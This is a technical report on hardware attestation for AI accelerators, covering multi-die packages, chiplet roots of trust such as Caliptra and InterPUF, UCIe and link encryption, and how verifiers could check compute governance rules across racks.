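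A short section of the specification covers chips made of several chiplets. CHIPS Alliance calls it "plausible" that one chiplet would have the only active security controller and serve all the others. In the process it describes, the primary chiplet starts up with Caliptra in the normal way. Each secondary chiplet begins the same start-up sequence from its own permanent memory, then waits for the link between the chiplets to become available. The primary chiplet fetches the secondary chiplets' firmware and streams it to them across the link. If several chiplets need the same firmware, the designer may choose to broadcast it.

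This procedure covers only firmware loading, which is part of what a verifier would want. The listed steps don't include a check that a secondary chiplet is genuine, protection for the link, or a rule for combining evidence from several chiplets. Two designers could follow the procedure and produce packages whose signatures entitle a verifier to draw quite different conclusions.

Giving every die its own root of trust would take very little silicon. The Caliptra root of trust occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre, which is 0.03 percent of a die at the reticle limit and about 0.2 percent of one of the MI325X's small compute dies. It starts up and produces its chain of certificates in less than 200 milliseconds. But the maker would have to give each die a secret and a certificate in the factory, and record which dies went into which package.

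### NVIDIA's attestation service

NVIDIA already attests packages with two compute dies through Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors data-centre GPUs for their owners. According to NVIDIA, a program on the host computer collects measurements that the GPU has signed and sends them to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. That service compares them with reference manifests, files of expected measurements that NVIDIA produces when it builds the GPU's start-up firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on the single-die Hopper.

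Routine remote checks of whole fleets are therefore practical, at least when the owner cooperates. The owner installs the monitoring program and sees the results on a dashboard. The service is not designed to catch an owner who does not want to respond to the checks.

NVIDIA also does nearly every job in the process, since it certifies the keys, publishes the reference values and judges the evidence. Even Intel, which runs its own attestation service, relies on NVIDIA's service to verify the GPU. A government could judge the evidence itself by running its own verifier, because NVIDIA publishes its manifests. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* shows separate entries for GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches. But the government would still need NVIDIA to tell it which devices are genuine and what their measurements should be. The US government might accept this reliance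 on NVIDIA more readily than a rival state would.

NVIDIA says GPU attestation proves that the hardware is genuine and running authentic NVIDIA firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the verifier reports about a GPU, and no entry concerns an individual die. Each GPU has one identity number, one hardware model and one certificate chain for its attestation report. Other entries give the driver and firmware versions, whether the measurements matched, and whether secure boot and debugging are on.

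That absence is only weak evidence about Blackwell. The same list still describes one check as confirming that the GPU is an Ampere or a Hopper, both single-die designs, so parts of the list may predate Blackwell. The list also describes the verifier's conclusions rather than the raw measurements, so the GPU could be measuring both dies and combining the results into a single "success".

Hopper's attestation measurements reflect at least some of the hardware configuration inside the package, as well as firmware. On some Hopper GPUs, NVIDIA repairs faulty high-bandwidth memory by permanently disabling the affected channel with fuses. The repair changes the measurements, so repaired GPUs with older drivers failed attestation even though nobody had tampered with them. NVIDIA had to release a driver that recognised the repair. These failures do not show that the GPU authenticated the memory dies,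 since it may only have read the fuse settings that record the repair.

The episode also illustrates a risk of attesting more parts. Legitimate repairs and replacements of each added part can look like tampering until someone updates the reference values.

NVIDIA publishes more about the parts of its switch systems than about the dies of its GPUs. In the switch systems, it pairs components such as the switch chips and the main processor's start-up firmware with external roots of trust, which are separate chips that measure both themselves and the component they protect. Each kind of pair has its own reference file, so a verifier can see which component failed, as in the router example in RFC 9334. The two switch chips share one file because they should run the same firmware except briefly during updates. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* extends SPDM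 attestation to the NVLink 6 switch chip and several network processors, with a root of trust either inside or outside the device.

NVIDIA's manifest for its network products includes only the measurements that affect the device's security. This is sensible for a customer worried about hackers. A regulator might also care about a setting that doesn't affect security but changes what a meter records, and would have to ask NVIDIA to add it to the manifest.

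### When one signature can speak for a package

A package doesn't necessarily need a signature from every die. Proposals that speak of "the chip" signing something implicitly rely on an argument like this one:

1. The lead die checks that the other dies are genuine and measures their firmware.
2. The other dies cannot run firmware that the lead die has not checked.
3. Nobody can alter the signals that pass between the dies.
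4. Nobody can exchange a die after the maker has assembled the package.

If all four premises are true and the key is safe, the lead die's signature covers the whole package. The key's safety depends mostly on physical protection. Policy papers seldom examine such premises. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, complains that they refer to "cryptographic attestation" without assessing whether anyone can build it or what attackers it would have to withstand.

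AMD's published account gives the premise about checking more support than NVIDIA's does. The anchor chiplet it describes could serve as a lead attester, and the other chiplets, which can identify themselves, could supply separate evidence. But AMD describes self-identification only as a capability, which does not establish that each of the eight compute dies in an MI325X has its own key.

CHIPS Alliance also lists Caliptra as a committed feature of AMD's server products. It says this when discussing AMD's importance as a maker of CPUs (the general-purpose processors in servers), so the commitment may not extend to AMD's AI accelerators.

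NVIDIA's attestation overview, list of claims and description of Fleet Intelligence do not explain which of Blackwell's dies holds the key or how that die checks the other. NVIDIA has contributed to the Caliptra specification, but that does not show that Blackwell uses it. The very fast link between Blackwell's dies might let one die read the other's state directly, but the link's speed would not make the reading trustworthy if firmware on the second die controls the reply.

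Enforcing the ban on unchecked firmware takes more than measurement. A root of trust that only measures can record that a die started with the wrong firmware, and a verifier can then refuse to trust the package, but the die keeps running. In Caliptra's "passive" mode, other circuits load most of the chip's firmware and report the measurements to Caliptra, so its record is only as complete as those reports. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) show the chip's own root of trust starting at the same time as Caliptra and sending it measurements. The specification guards against one kind of gap in the record. Before its main firmware loads, Caliptra can hold at most eight measurements from the rest of the chip, and if the chip sends more, attestation must stay off until the next full restart.

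In the fuller "subsystem" mode, Caliptra can also prevent firmware from running. It compares each piece with a signed list and sets a signal that allows the firmware to start only if they match. CHIPS Alliance requires designers to build the chip so that nothing runs before that signal. It is plausible that nothing runs early on secondary chiplets either, if they can get their firmware only from the primary one, as in the multi-chiplet procedure. But the specification leaves circuits outside Caliptra's boundary to each designer, so a verifier would need evidence about the finished product as well as the name of its root of trust.

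NVIDIA reports a single value per GPU for whether secure boot is on. The published definition does not specify whether that value covers both of Blackwell's dies, though it is reasonable to assume that it does.

A die might also restart after the package has passed its check. Caliptra handles this by keeping a restart counter and a cumulative record for each component of the chip. Suppose a component starts with firmware A, restarts once, updates to firmware B and then restarts twice more. Its record corresponds to the sequence A, A, B, B, B, which a verifier can reconstruct from the counter and a log of the updates. If a designer treated each die as a component, the lead die's signature could cover both the first start and any later restarts of the other dies.

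A package differs most from a single die in how exposed its signals are to attackers. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue for putting a governance processor on the main chip partly because attackers would find it much harder to modify signals that stay within the chip. Signals between dies stay inside the package, so they are harder to reach than signals on a circuit board but, in principle, easier to reach than signals within a die.

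Caliptra's threat model includes an attacker who probes or manipulates the outside pins of the package, but excludes attacks that involve opening it. That limit is reasonable for a cloud company protecting its servers, but a government dealing with a hostile owner would need to establish that the package had not been opened. Encrypting the signals between dies, or authenticating them with keys on both dies, would reduce the dependence on the package. At an October 2026 session listed by CHIPS Alliance (2026), speakers from Marvell and Altera presented a related method for use within a chip, which encrypts keys as they travel from Caliptra to other circuits. NVIDIA's list of GPU claims has no entry for the state or protection of the link between Blackwell's dies.

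Replacing a die in a finished package is probably the least attractive attack for an owner. The owner would have to separate parts that the factory bonded together, find a working replacement, and repeat the job for every GPU. Changing firmware or interfering with the link would usually gain the owner more. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, rather than absolute protection. But a signature sent over a network cannot show marks on a package, so someone would have to inspect the hardware.

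The fourth premise can also partly replace the first. If a maker issues a package's certificate after assembly, records which dies are inside, and can rely on nobody exchanging them, the lead die only has to measure its neighbours' firmware at each start-up, without also proving that they are genuine. CHIPS Alliance places the certificate in the manufacturing process but leaves testing and set-up after manufacture outside Caliptra's scope, so the specification does not guarantee such a record. If the maker issued the certificate for a bare die, it could not list the die's neighbours because the package had not yet been assembled.

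For Blackwell, a verifier can probably rely on the hardware model to establish which compute dies are present. NVIDIA designs both dies and sells a standard product, so a valid certificate for a Blackwell GPU implies that it has two compute dies. This inference depends on NVIDIA's word and the integrity of the package, with no fresh measurement of the second die. That may be good enough to identify a GPU or track where it went, but it is weaker support for a rule about what both dies run. The inference would fail for packages whose dies vary from one unit to the next or come from different makers.

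## Research designs for packages whose dies come from different makers

A separate line of research on packages with dies from several companies takes the perspective of the integrator, the company that buys the dies and combines them into a product. Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues explain in *ToSHI* that an integrator gets no information about the designs inside the dies it buys, and they knew of no independent body that validates chiplets. The integrator therefore has to worry about counterfeits and about hardware Trojans, which are malicious circuits added to a die during design or manufacture.

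Packages that combine dies from different makers are mostly a future problem. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, observe that in existing products one company designs nearly all the chiplets and a second manufactures them. ("2.5D" means placing dies side by side on an interposer.) They expect lower costs to push integrators towards many suppliers, some of them untrustworthy. The research designs differ mainly in which component the integrator must trust.

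### An interposer that checks every transaction

Unlike a passive interposer, which contains only wiring, an active interposer also contains transistors, so it can inspect the signals it carries. Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues proposed using an active interposer to police the traffic between dies in *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), and developed the idea in *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020). They assume that the dies contain Trojans or run malicious software, and require only the interposer and the final assembly to be trustworthy. This is practical because the interposer's circuits are simple enough for an older manufacturing process, which a trusted factory is more likely to offer.

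In their demonstration, four processor chiplets with 16 small Arm cores each share four memory chiplets. A request from a core to a memory chiplet goes through three steps:

1. The interposer's port adds the core's identity number to the request. The number is wired into the port, so one core cannot pose as another.
2. A monitor in front of the memory looks for a policy that allows this core to read or write at this address.
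3. If there is one, the request goes through. Otherwise the monitor drops it, returns an error and alerts a small trusted processor inside the interposer.

A policy defines a range of addresses with a starting pattern A and a mask M, which marks the bits that may vary. The range runs from (A AND NOT M) to (A OR M). If A is 1000 and M is 0011 in binary, the core may use addresses 1000 to 1011, or 8 to 11 in decimal. The monitor can check an address against the range with a few bitwise operations and without an extra clock cycle. A second type of policy stops a core from writing particular data, such as a secret key, to a given range. It delays the writes it covers by one cycle.

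In one simulation, the cores shared the work of a Fourier transform, a common calculation in signal processing. When one core tried to overwrite the address where another kept its result, the monitor blocked the write.

Williams and colleagues found a gap in this scheme. Processors store local copies of shared data and exchange "coherence" messages to keep the copies consistent. The original monitors do not check these messages, so a malicious die could use them to reach data that the policies forbid it to access. Their design adds checkers where messages enter the interposer's network to verify that the sender has permission for the address. Other checkers at the memory controllers block broadcasts to dies that are not permitted to receive them.

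The design's main strength is that it checks continuously, but it can check only what crosses the interposer, not the arithmetic inside a die. The wired-in number identifies a port rather than the die attached to it, so a substitute die would have the same number as the die it replaced. Williams and colleagues leave secure boot to future work, so the interposer doesn't yet establish what firmware any die is running. Of the four premises that let one signature cover a package, the design mainly supports the one about signals between dies.

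The base dies in AMD's MI325X are not security monitors, but they show that putting active silicon under the compute dies is commercially practical.

### A separate security die

An integrator could instead keep the interposer passive and put the security functions on a separate die. According to Williams and colleagues, this die is usually a central authority that checks whether the other chiplets are genuine and sets up authenticated links between them. It would be a natural lead attester for the package.

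*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) describes two designs of this general kind. PQC-HI authenticates chiplets and exchanges keys with cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. SECT-HI protects the testing of finished packages by encrypting the test outputs and embedding watermarks, so that only verified packages go into use. The paper objects that such modules add cost and complexity and give attackers an obvious target to bypass.

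A die that only authenticates its neighbours exchanges just a few messages with them. If it also polices their traffic, all of that traffic must pass through it, and Nabeel and colleagues warn that this may limit bandwidth. The second processor in flexHEG is in a similar position. Bandwidth would be less of a problem there if only traffic entering and leaving the accelerator passed through that processor, because links between packages are much slower than links between dies.

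Williams and colleagues also object that an untrustworthy factory could compromise the security die itself, and that the die can monitor only the messages that reach it. The first objection is not decisive, because an integrator could have a trusted factory make the security die too, as Nabeel and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. In their 2020 paper, they argued that paying for trusted manufacture of both a security die and an interposer might cancel out the savings from buying chiplets on the open market.

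### Authentication shared among the dies

SAFE-SiP uses multi-party computation instead of a security die. Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without showing each other those inputs. Here, the secret is an identifying code that a circuit on each chiplet generates. Although the paper's term for this code is "signature", it is not a digital signature of the kind used in attestation. Vendors want to hide the code from the integrator and the factory, which could otherwise use it to pass off copies as genuine.

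The chiplet "garbles" its code by replacing each bit with a longer string made from random labels, then hashes the result. Garbling a code of W bits with labels of κ bits makes it W × κ bits long, so a 64-bit code with 64-bit labels grows to 4,096 bits. After assembly, a trusted chiplet belonging to the integrator compares the hash with the vendor's reference values and stores the verified hash in write-once memory. The package repeats the check at every start-up and disables any chiplet whose hash doesn't match.

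Tashdid and colleagues say that fresh random numbers prevent replay, the reuse of a recorded answer. The paper does not explain how the design does this while still producing a hash that matches the stored one. The hash would not match if the labels changed at every start-up, but the same answer would be valid every time if they never changed.

SAFE-SiP also leaves the final verdict to one chiplet. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) divides that job among several of the integrator's chiplets, which first check one another and then check the rest together. Each holds only a share of the secret, so none can approve a die alone. A nonce in every session guards against replay. If a chiplet fails the check, other members of the group repeat it over different wires to find out whether the chiplet or the wiring is at fault.

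AuthenTree drops the garbling circuit and relies on hashing, which its designers consider sufficient. They describe the check as happening once, at set-up. Sharing the verdict protects against the failure of one chiplet, but if the same company designed every chiplet in the group, a design flaw could affect them all.

Both designs establish where a die came from, but they don't detect a Trojan in a die from the expected vendor if the Trojan doesn't alter the authentication circuit.

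### An identity from the interposer's wiring

Tiny manufacturing differences affect how fast signals travel along an interposer's wires, so no two interposers are exactly alike. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that turns such differences into an identity. In *InterPUF*, Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (2026) propose building a PUF into an interposer whose routes an operator can reconfigure.

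The interposer sends signals along two routes of equal length and records which arrives first. Each race that reliably has the same winner contributes one bit. A grid of 16 by 16 routing points would give 320 to 640 candidate bits, enough for a 256-bit fingerprint after the controller discards the unstable ones. At enrolment, which has to happen in a trusted setting, each chiplet calculates

commitment = hash(chiplet identity, chiplet secret, interposer fingerprint, enrolment tag)

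and the interposer stores the result. In later checks, the interposer and the chiplet use multi-party computation to recalculate the commitment without revealing their secrets. The interposer learns only whether it matches and receives a token tied to that session's nonce.

This ties the chiplet to one particular interposer. A genuine die in a different package would fail, because that package's interposer has a different fingerprint. InterPUF thus offers a way to show that two valid signatures come from parts of the same device, a problem that Richardson and colleagues leave open in their taxonomy of attesters.

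The interposer can also test itself for tampering. It sends signals along two equally slow routes, then speeds up the route whose signal arrives later, one stage at a time, until that signal arrives first. The number of stages this takes should be similar for every pair of routes on an unaltered interposer, so an unusual number suggests that someone has altered a route. The controller can repeat the test at start-up or when the package isn't busy.

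So far the evidence for InterPUF comes from synthesis (software that converts a design into logic gates and estimates their size, speed and power use) and from simulations of five imaginary chips. The simulated responses were 98.2 percent reliable. If that were the reliability of each bit in the fingerprint, all 256 bits would come out right less than 1 percent of the time (0.982²⁵⁶), and a single wrong bit changes the whole hash. The design relies on filtering and majority votes to make the fingerprint much more reliable. The designers have yet to build a prototype, so it is not known whether these methods would work well enough on a hot, ageing interposer. They also note that most interposers still have fixed wiring, so an AI processor would need a new kind of interposer to use the scheme.

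### What the designs cost

| Design | Added area | Added power | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer monitors | 9.2% more cell area, same die area | 13% | Longest signal path 1.1% slower | Simulation and full layout |
| SAFE-SiP | 1.2–7.9% of cell area | 2.1–34% | 96–192 clock cycles | Synthesis |
| AuthenTree | 0.5–2.0% | 0.1–1.8% | Under 1 microsecond | Synthesis, simulation and FPGA tools |
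| InterPUF, interposer part | 0.05–0.23% | Up to 0.07% | About 2 nanoseconds | Synthesis and simulation |
| InterPUF, each chiplet | 0.5–2.0% | 0.1–1.8% | 5–30 microseconds | Synthesis; delay calculated |

(FPGAs are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, which makes them useful for prototypes.)

Authentication would add less overhead to an AI processor than the percentages suggest. With 64-bit labels, SAFE-SiP adds about 4.4 milliwatts to every design tested, and the 34 percent figure comes from a processor core that uses only 13 milliwatts in total. AuthenTree occupies about 0.007 square millimetres, which is less than a thousandth of one percent of a die at the reticle limit.

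Tashdid and colleagues also compare AuthenTree with the security-module designs. They report that SECT-HI occupies 5.11 square millimetres and takes 280 milliseconds, while PQC-HI takes 1 to 10 milliseconds per round. They stress that SECT-HI is over 700 times the size of AuthenTree, but it does a different job, and its area would equal only about 0.3 percent of the compute silicon in a Rubin package. A 280-millisecond delay at start-up would hardly matter for a processor that then trains a model for weeks.

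The areas Tashdid and colleagues report for InterPUF's circuit on each chiplet probably leave out the garbling hardware it needs for its two-party check. They match AuthenTree's areas to within rounding for all five test designs, and AuthenTree has no garbling circuit. The true area is therefore likely to be larger, though still small by the standards of a GPU.

The overhead of continuous checking, by contrast, depends on the traffic. In the layout by Nabeel and colleagues, the monitors and their policy registers more than tripled the number of logic cells in the interposer, from about 70,000 to 249,000. The interposer did not grow, because the chiplets on top of it determine its size. But each monitor had only 16 address policies and 16 data policies, and most of the added overhead roughly doubled each time the number of policies doubled.

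The demonstration was also slow. A signal takes 9.83 nanoseconds to travel its longest path, which limits the clock to about 102 megahertz. If a monitor handles one 32-bit word per cycle, it can check about 0.4 gigabytes per second. A single memory stack in a Rubin GPU supplies nearly 7,000 times as much data. Wider circuits and a newer manufacturing process would close much of that gap, but a newer process would weaken the argument that almost any trusted factory could make the interposer.

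The later work is somewhat more reassuring. Williams and colleagues report that the coherence checkers slow a 64-core system by about 4 percent on average, and by more for programs that generate a lot of coherence traffic. They also report that a secured design with an active interposer used 3.2 percent less power than an unsecured design with a passive one. That comparison makes the security features look better than they are, because the active interposer brings other improvements, such as voltage regulators closer to the circuits they supply.

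### What the UCIe standard provides

Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe), an open industry standard for links between dies, is the most likely way for ideas of this kind to reach products from several makers. Vashistha and colleagues called its first version "silent" on security policies because it relied on protections developed for PCIe and CXL, the older links whose protocols it carries.

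The UCIe Consortium's *UCIe Tutorial* (2023) included secure boot and firmware authentication in its outline of a full chiplet system. Version 2.0 of the standard added optional functions for managing chiplets, including firmware download, telemetry and some aspects of security.

The UCIe Consortium's *Specifications* page summarises a later amendment that added more specific security features. Each chiplet has a hardened module called a Chiplet Trust Agent. A Security Director for the package checks that every chiplet is in the expected state, both at start-up and during operation. The amendment defines standard states for manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life. It also standardises control over each chiplet's test and debug interfaces, which is valuable for governance because debugging access can let someone bypass a chip's normal restrictions.

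UCIe 4.0 includes this trusted reporting and adds protection against changes to management messages. TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration* dates the specification's release to 12 November 2026, so products that use it probably won't appear for some time. The Consortium's summary of the new security features mentions protection for management channels but no equivalent for the main data traffic between dies.

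The Security Director verifies chiplets with symmetric keys, which both sides share. This is fast, but anyone who can check a chiplet's message could also have produced it. The Director therefore cannot forward the message as proof to an outside verifier, who would have to rely on the Director's verdict.

### When the owner is the adversary

Most of this research assumes that the integrator is honest and that the dies may not be trustworthy. Under a rule on AI chips, the concern is instead that the owner might cheat, and the dies may all be genuine.

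Nabeel and colleagues exclude physical attacks by malicious end-users. They also assume that whoever loads programs and policies into the system is trustworthy, which in a data centre would be the owner. They mention that cryptography could restrict who can load them. For governance, the maker or a regulator would need to control the keys.

On that condition, a useful part of the guarantee still holds. The design already allows for malicious software on every die, and the interposer works the same way whether that software comes from a hacker or the owner. The owner therefore could not get a forbidden transaction past the monitors by changing software alone. The design offers no assurance if the owner opens the package, so the guarantee then depends on a secure enclosure.

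SAFE-SiP and AuthenTree lose more of their value because they detect substitute dies, while an owner is more likely to alter the firmware. A genuine die with altered firmware still has the right identifying code. The two designs can provide evidence that the package contains the expected parts, which would help an official who has to add up readings from several dies. AuthenTree checks only once, so its evidence would become less reliable over the years that an owner has the device.

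InterPUF comes closest to addressing the governance problem. Its threat model includes end-users, because an owner might reconfigure the interposer after deployment. It links the dies to the interposer, which would make a swapped die detectable, and it can repeat its checks in the field. Full protection against side channels, such as leaks through power use or timing, is outside its scope. Wear could also change a genuine interposer's delays enough to cause a false alarm, which would be costly in a large training run.

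None of these papers describes a signed report to a verifier outside the package. The interposer blocks a transaction, SAFE-SiP disables a chiplet, and InterPUF can keep a log of tokens. This is enough for an integrator who mainly wants the package to protect itself. A regulator would learn nothing unless a root of trust added the results to its own attestation, and the regulator would then depend on that root of trust as well.

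A treaty between rival states would also need a factory that both sides trust. The parties would have more factories to choose from for the interposer than for a security circuit inside a leading-edge compute die. Nabeel and colleagues used a 90-nanometre process for their interposer, and far more factories can manufacture at 90 nanometres than can make the compute dies. The parties would still need to watch the assembly, because the design's guarantees begin only once the trusted interposer is in the package and every die is connected through it.

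## Links between packages and rack-scale systems

The maker fixes the connections between dies inside a package, but the owner can rearrange the cables, switches and network cards that link packages together. Large training runs spread their work over many packages, so a rule about such a run depends on the links between packages as well as on the processors.

A protected link can provide four safeguards. Encryption stops an eavesdropper from reading the data. An authentication tag, a short code that the sender calculates from the data and a secret key, lets the receiver detect changes. A message counter stops an attacker from replaying an old message. When the link starts up, the two devices exchange certificates that identify them to each other. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how NVIDIA provides the first three with a standard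 method called AES-GCM. The certificates matter most for a rule about which chips may work together, because the rule depends more on the devices' identities than on the secrecy of their data.

### What each link offers

PCIe is the general-purpose link between a server's CPU and its GPUs, network cards and drives. Its Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) extension protects traffic on the wire, and its TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that its operator cannot look into. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the CPU and the GPU must both support IDE and TDISP, and any PCIe switch between them must let the encrypted traffic through. Otherwise, the CPU and GPU exchange software-encrypted data through shared memory, which is slower. CXL, which uses the same wiring as PCIe and lets processors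 share memory, has its own version of IDE and, since 2023, a counterpart to TDISP.

NVLink carries data between NVIDIA's GPUs much faster than PCIe can, and NVIDIA added encryption to it with Blackwell. NVLink Fusion opens the link to other companies' processors. NVIDIA's slide deck *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) shows a design in which another maker's compute die connects through UCIe to an NVLink chiplet in the same package. Amazon plans to use NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 processor, and NVIDIA lists d-Matrix, a maker of inference chips, among other adopters. A certificate for the NVLink chiplet would not identify the compute die behind it unless the chiplet had checked that die. NVIDIA does not mention encryption or attestation in the slides or on its product page for NVLink Fusion, so it is unclear whether a mixed group of processors gets the same protection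 as a group of NVIDIA GPUs.

UALink is an open alternative to NVLink, backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and others. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes "pods" of up to 1,024 accelerators in one to four racks, with cables shorter than four metres. According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, the standard's designers at first left security to other layers of the system and added it partway through development. The feature, UALinkSec, encrypts data from one accelerator to another, so the switches between them do not need the keys. But encryption is optional, protection against altered or replayed data is a further option, and software under the tenant's control configures both. This arrangement suits a tenant who wants to hide data from a cloud company, but would not suit a regulator whose concern is the tenant. UALink does not specify links between pods.

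Some switches also do arithmetic, such as adding up results from many accelerators. NVLink switches can do this, and Converge Digest's *UALink 2.0 Adds In-Network Compute, Chiplet Support, and 200G Performance* (2026) reports that the UALink 2.0 release of April 2026 added this capability to that standard. A switch must decrypt numbers protected by ordinary encryption before it can add them, so it needs the keys, and a verifier has to trust it as well as the accelerators.

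Traffic between racks usually travels over Ethernet or InfiniBand. Broadcom's (2026) slides comparing Ethernet inside and between racks list two security methods, MACsec and PSP, for both settings. They list a group-key method only for links between racks and proprietary methods only for links inside them. MACsec normally protects one hop at a time, so each switch along the way decrypts the data.

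Optical links use light to carry the same data, and encryption applied before the conversion still works. Their longer reach matters more for monitoring. NVIDIA's current 72-GPU groups use copper cables inside one rack, but NVIDIA's *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory* describes plans for groups of up to 1,152 accelerators and for optics built into the switch packages. An inspector could no longer tell where such a group ends by looking at one rack.

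### Why mixed links weaken the chain

During training, data might travel over NVLink to a second GPU, over PCIe to a network card, and over Ethernet to another rack. If these links are encrypted separately, the data is readable inside every device that decrypts it and on any link left unencrypted. An attacker needs access to only one of these places, and stronger encryption on the other links does not help. Encrypting the data from the first accelerator to the last avoids this, because the devices and links in between carry only encrypted data.

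Attestation has a similar weakness. As with the dies in a package, valid signatures from eight GPUs do not show that the GPUs exchange data only with one another unless the links authenticate the devices at each end. A ninth accelerator on the same switches might take part in the computation without appearing in the evidence.

### From one protected GPU to a protected rack

NVIDIA sells link protection as part of confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and models hidden from whoever operates the machine. The largest group in which it encrypts all the traffic has grown from one Hopper GPU to eight Blackwells and then to 72 Rubins:

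| System | GPUs in one protected group | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | 1 | Encrypted | None |
| Hopper, "Protected PCIe" mode | 8 | Encrypted | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell, multi-GPU mode | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA could attest all eight GPUs and the four switches that joined them, but anyone able to tap the connections between them could read the traffic. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that users who wanted protection between Hopper GPUs had to send the data through the host computer instead.

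*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports tests of confidential computing on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. Two GPUs in a protected group exchanged 510 gigabytes per second over encrypted NVLink. With NVLink switched off, the software fell back to an ordinary network connection at about 10 megabytes per second, roughly 50,000 times slower. The tests did not compare encrypted with unencrypted NVLink, so they do not show how much encryption slows the link.

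The tests also covered separation between customers. The server's management software offered 15 ways to group the GPUs, from single GPUs to all eight. Two customers used separate pairs at the same time, and each could see only its own two GPUs. Two groups of four started with encryption, and both passed attestation. A software fault prevented the testers from confirming that computation worked across all eight.

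Support for these features can arrive well after the hardware. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described the multi-GPU mode for Blackwell, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed Blackwell only for single-GPU use. By 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reported support for up to eight GPUs. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance. In its tests of one large language model, throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent.

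NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin rack has "a unified security domain" that covers its 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their interconnects. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin the first rack-scale platform to offer this across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink. The rack is in full production, but its protection has less published testing than Blackwell's. The rack connects to others through InfiniBand and Ethernet, so a training run that spans racks still needs protection on those networks.

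All of this protects a tenant's data from an operator. In governance, the operator and the tenant may be the same company, which can choose to leave the protection off. NVIDIA's threat model includes basic physical attacks, such as a device inserted to read a PCIe connection, but excludes sophisticated ones. A government could reuse the encryption circuits, but it would need much stronger physical protection and a way to make their use compulsory.

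### What a verifier receives

NVIDIA's attestation service originally checked GPUs one at a time, but in August 2024 NVIDIA added requests that cover several GPUs or several switches. The service returns an overall verdict and a separate set of claims for each device, labelled "gpu-0", "switch-0" and so on. The overall verdict is the service's summary of the evidence and does not come from a key that represents the whole machine.

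The verifier also needs evidence about the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system where a signed report from an Intel CPU accompanies the GPU's report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after the check succeeds. Intel says the CPU's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the secure channel between them. A genuine GPU report therefore provides much less assurance if an attacker has compromised the CPU's environment.

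In an IETF draft, Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad (2026), in *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation*, engineers from Microsoft and NVIDIA, propose something closer to one statement for a whole machine. At present, they write, a server with N devices takes N separate requests and returns N separately signed answers, and the verifier has to work out how the devices fit together. A Vera Rubin rack has 108 GPUs and CPUs, before counting switches and network cards. Their proposal works like this:

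1. The verifier sends one nonce, and each device uses it in its own signed evidence.
2. A collecting program, which nobody has to trust, gathers the evidence.
3. The server's root of trust signs a single token with its own measurements and a hash of each device's evidence.
4. The verifier checks that signature, recalculates the hashes, and checks each device's own signature.

The collecting program can't forge evidence, but it can leave a device out before the root of trust signs. The verifier would notice only by comparing the token with a trusted list of what the server should contain. This gap is serious for a rule that limits group size, because such a rule gives an owner a reason to leave accelerators out. The draft also doesn't prove that a device is physically in its slot, or prevent a relay, in which a device elsewhere supplies the answers.

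These problems apply to racks too. In the abstract of a June conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of NVIDIA, say that attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system" is a challenge. The problems they say NVIDIA has met include binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution. A verifier can expect an overall result for a rack, but for now that result depends on separate claims about the parts and on someone's record of which parts belong in the rack.

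### Encrypted clusters in flexHEG

The flexHEG designers want the hardware to control which accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne call this encrypted cluster formation. They require communication between flexHEG devices to be confidential and authenticated, partly because an owner who could read the network traffic might get around a rule about how accelerators share data. The other reason is that when a rule applies to a job running on many accelerators, the devices have to coordinate.

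The governance processor in each enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne call the guarantee processor, would handle the encryption because it sits on the accelerator's data path. Before two accelerators exchanged data, their guarantee processors would authenticate each other and agree on a key. They would then encrypt everything that left the enclosures, so an accelerator outside the group could not use any data it received. The owner could route the traffic through any switches or cables without having to prove what they were.

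O'Gara and colleagues explain how the same idea could limit the size of a cluster. If high-performance chips encrypted all their outgoing traffic, whoever issued the decryption keys could decide how many chips were connected. They add that AI companies would benefit, since encrypted links make it harder to steal a model by tapping the network.

UALinkSec and NVIDIA's confidential computing use similar cryptography but leave control with the customer, whereas a flexHEG device would follow rules that the customer could not change alone. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that existing confidential computing blocks other companies' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which an add-on guarantee processor might need to do. They thought NVIDIA might have to change this anyway to support efficient confidential computing across several servers.

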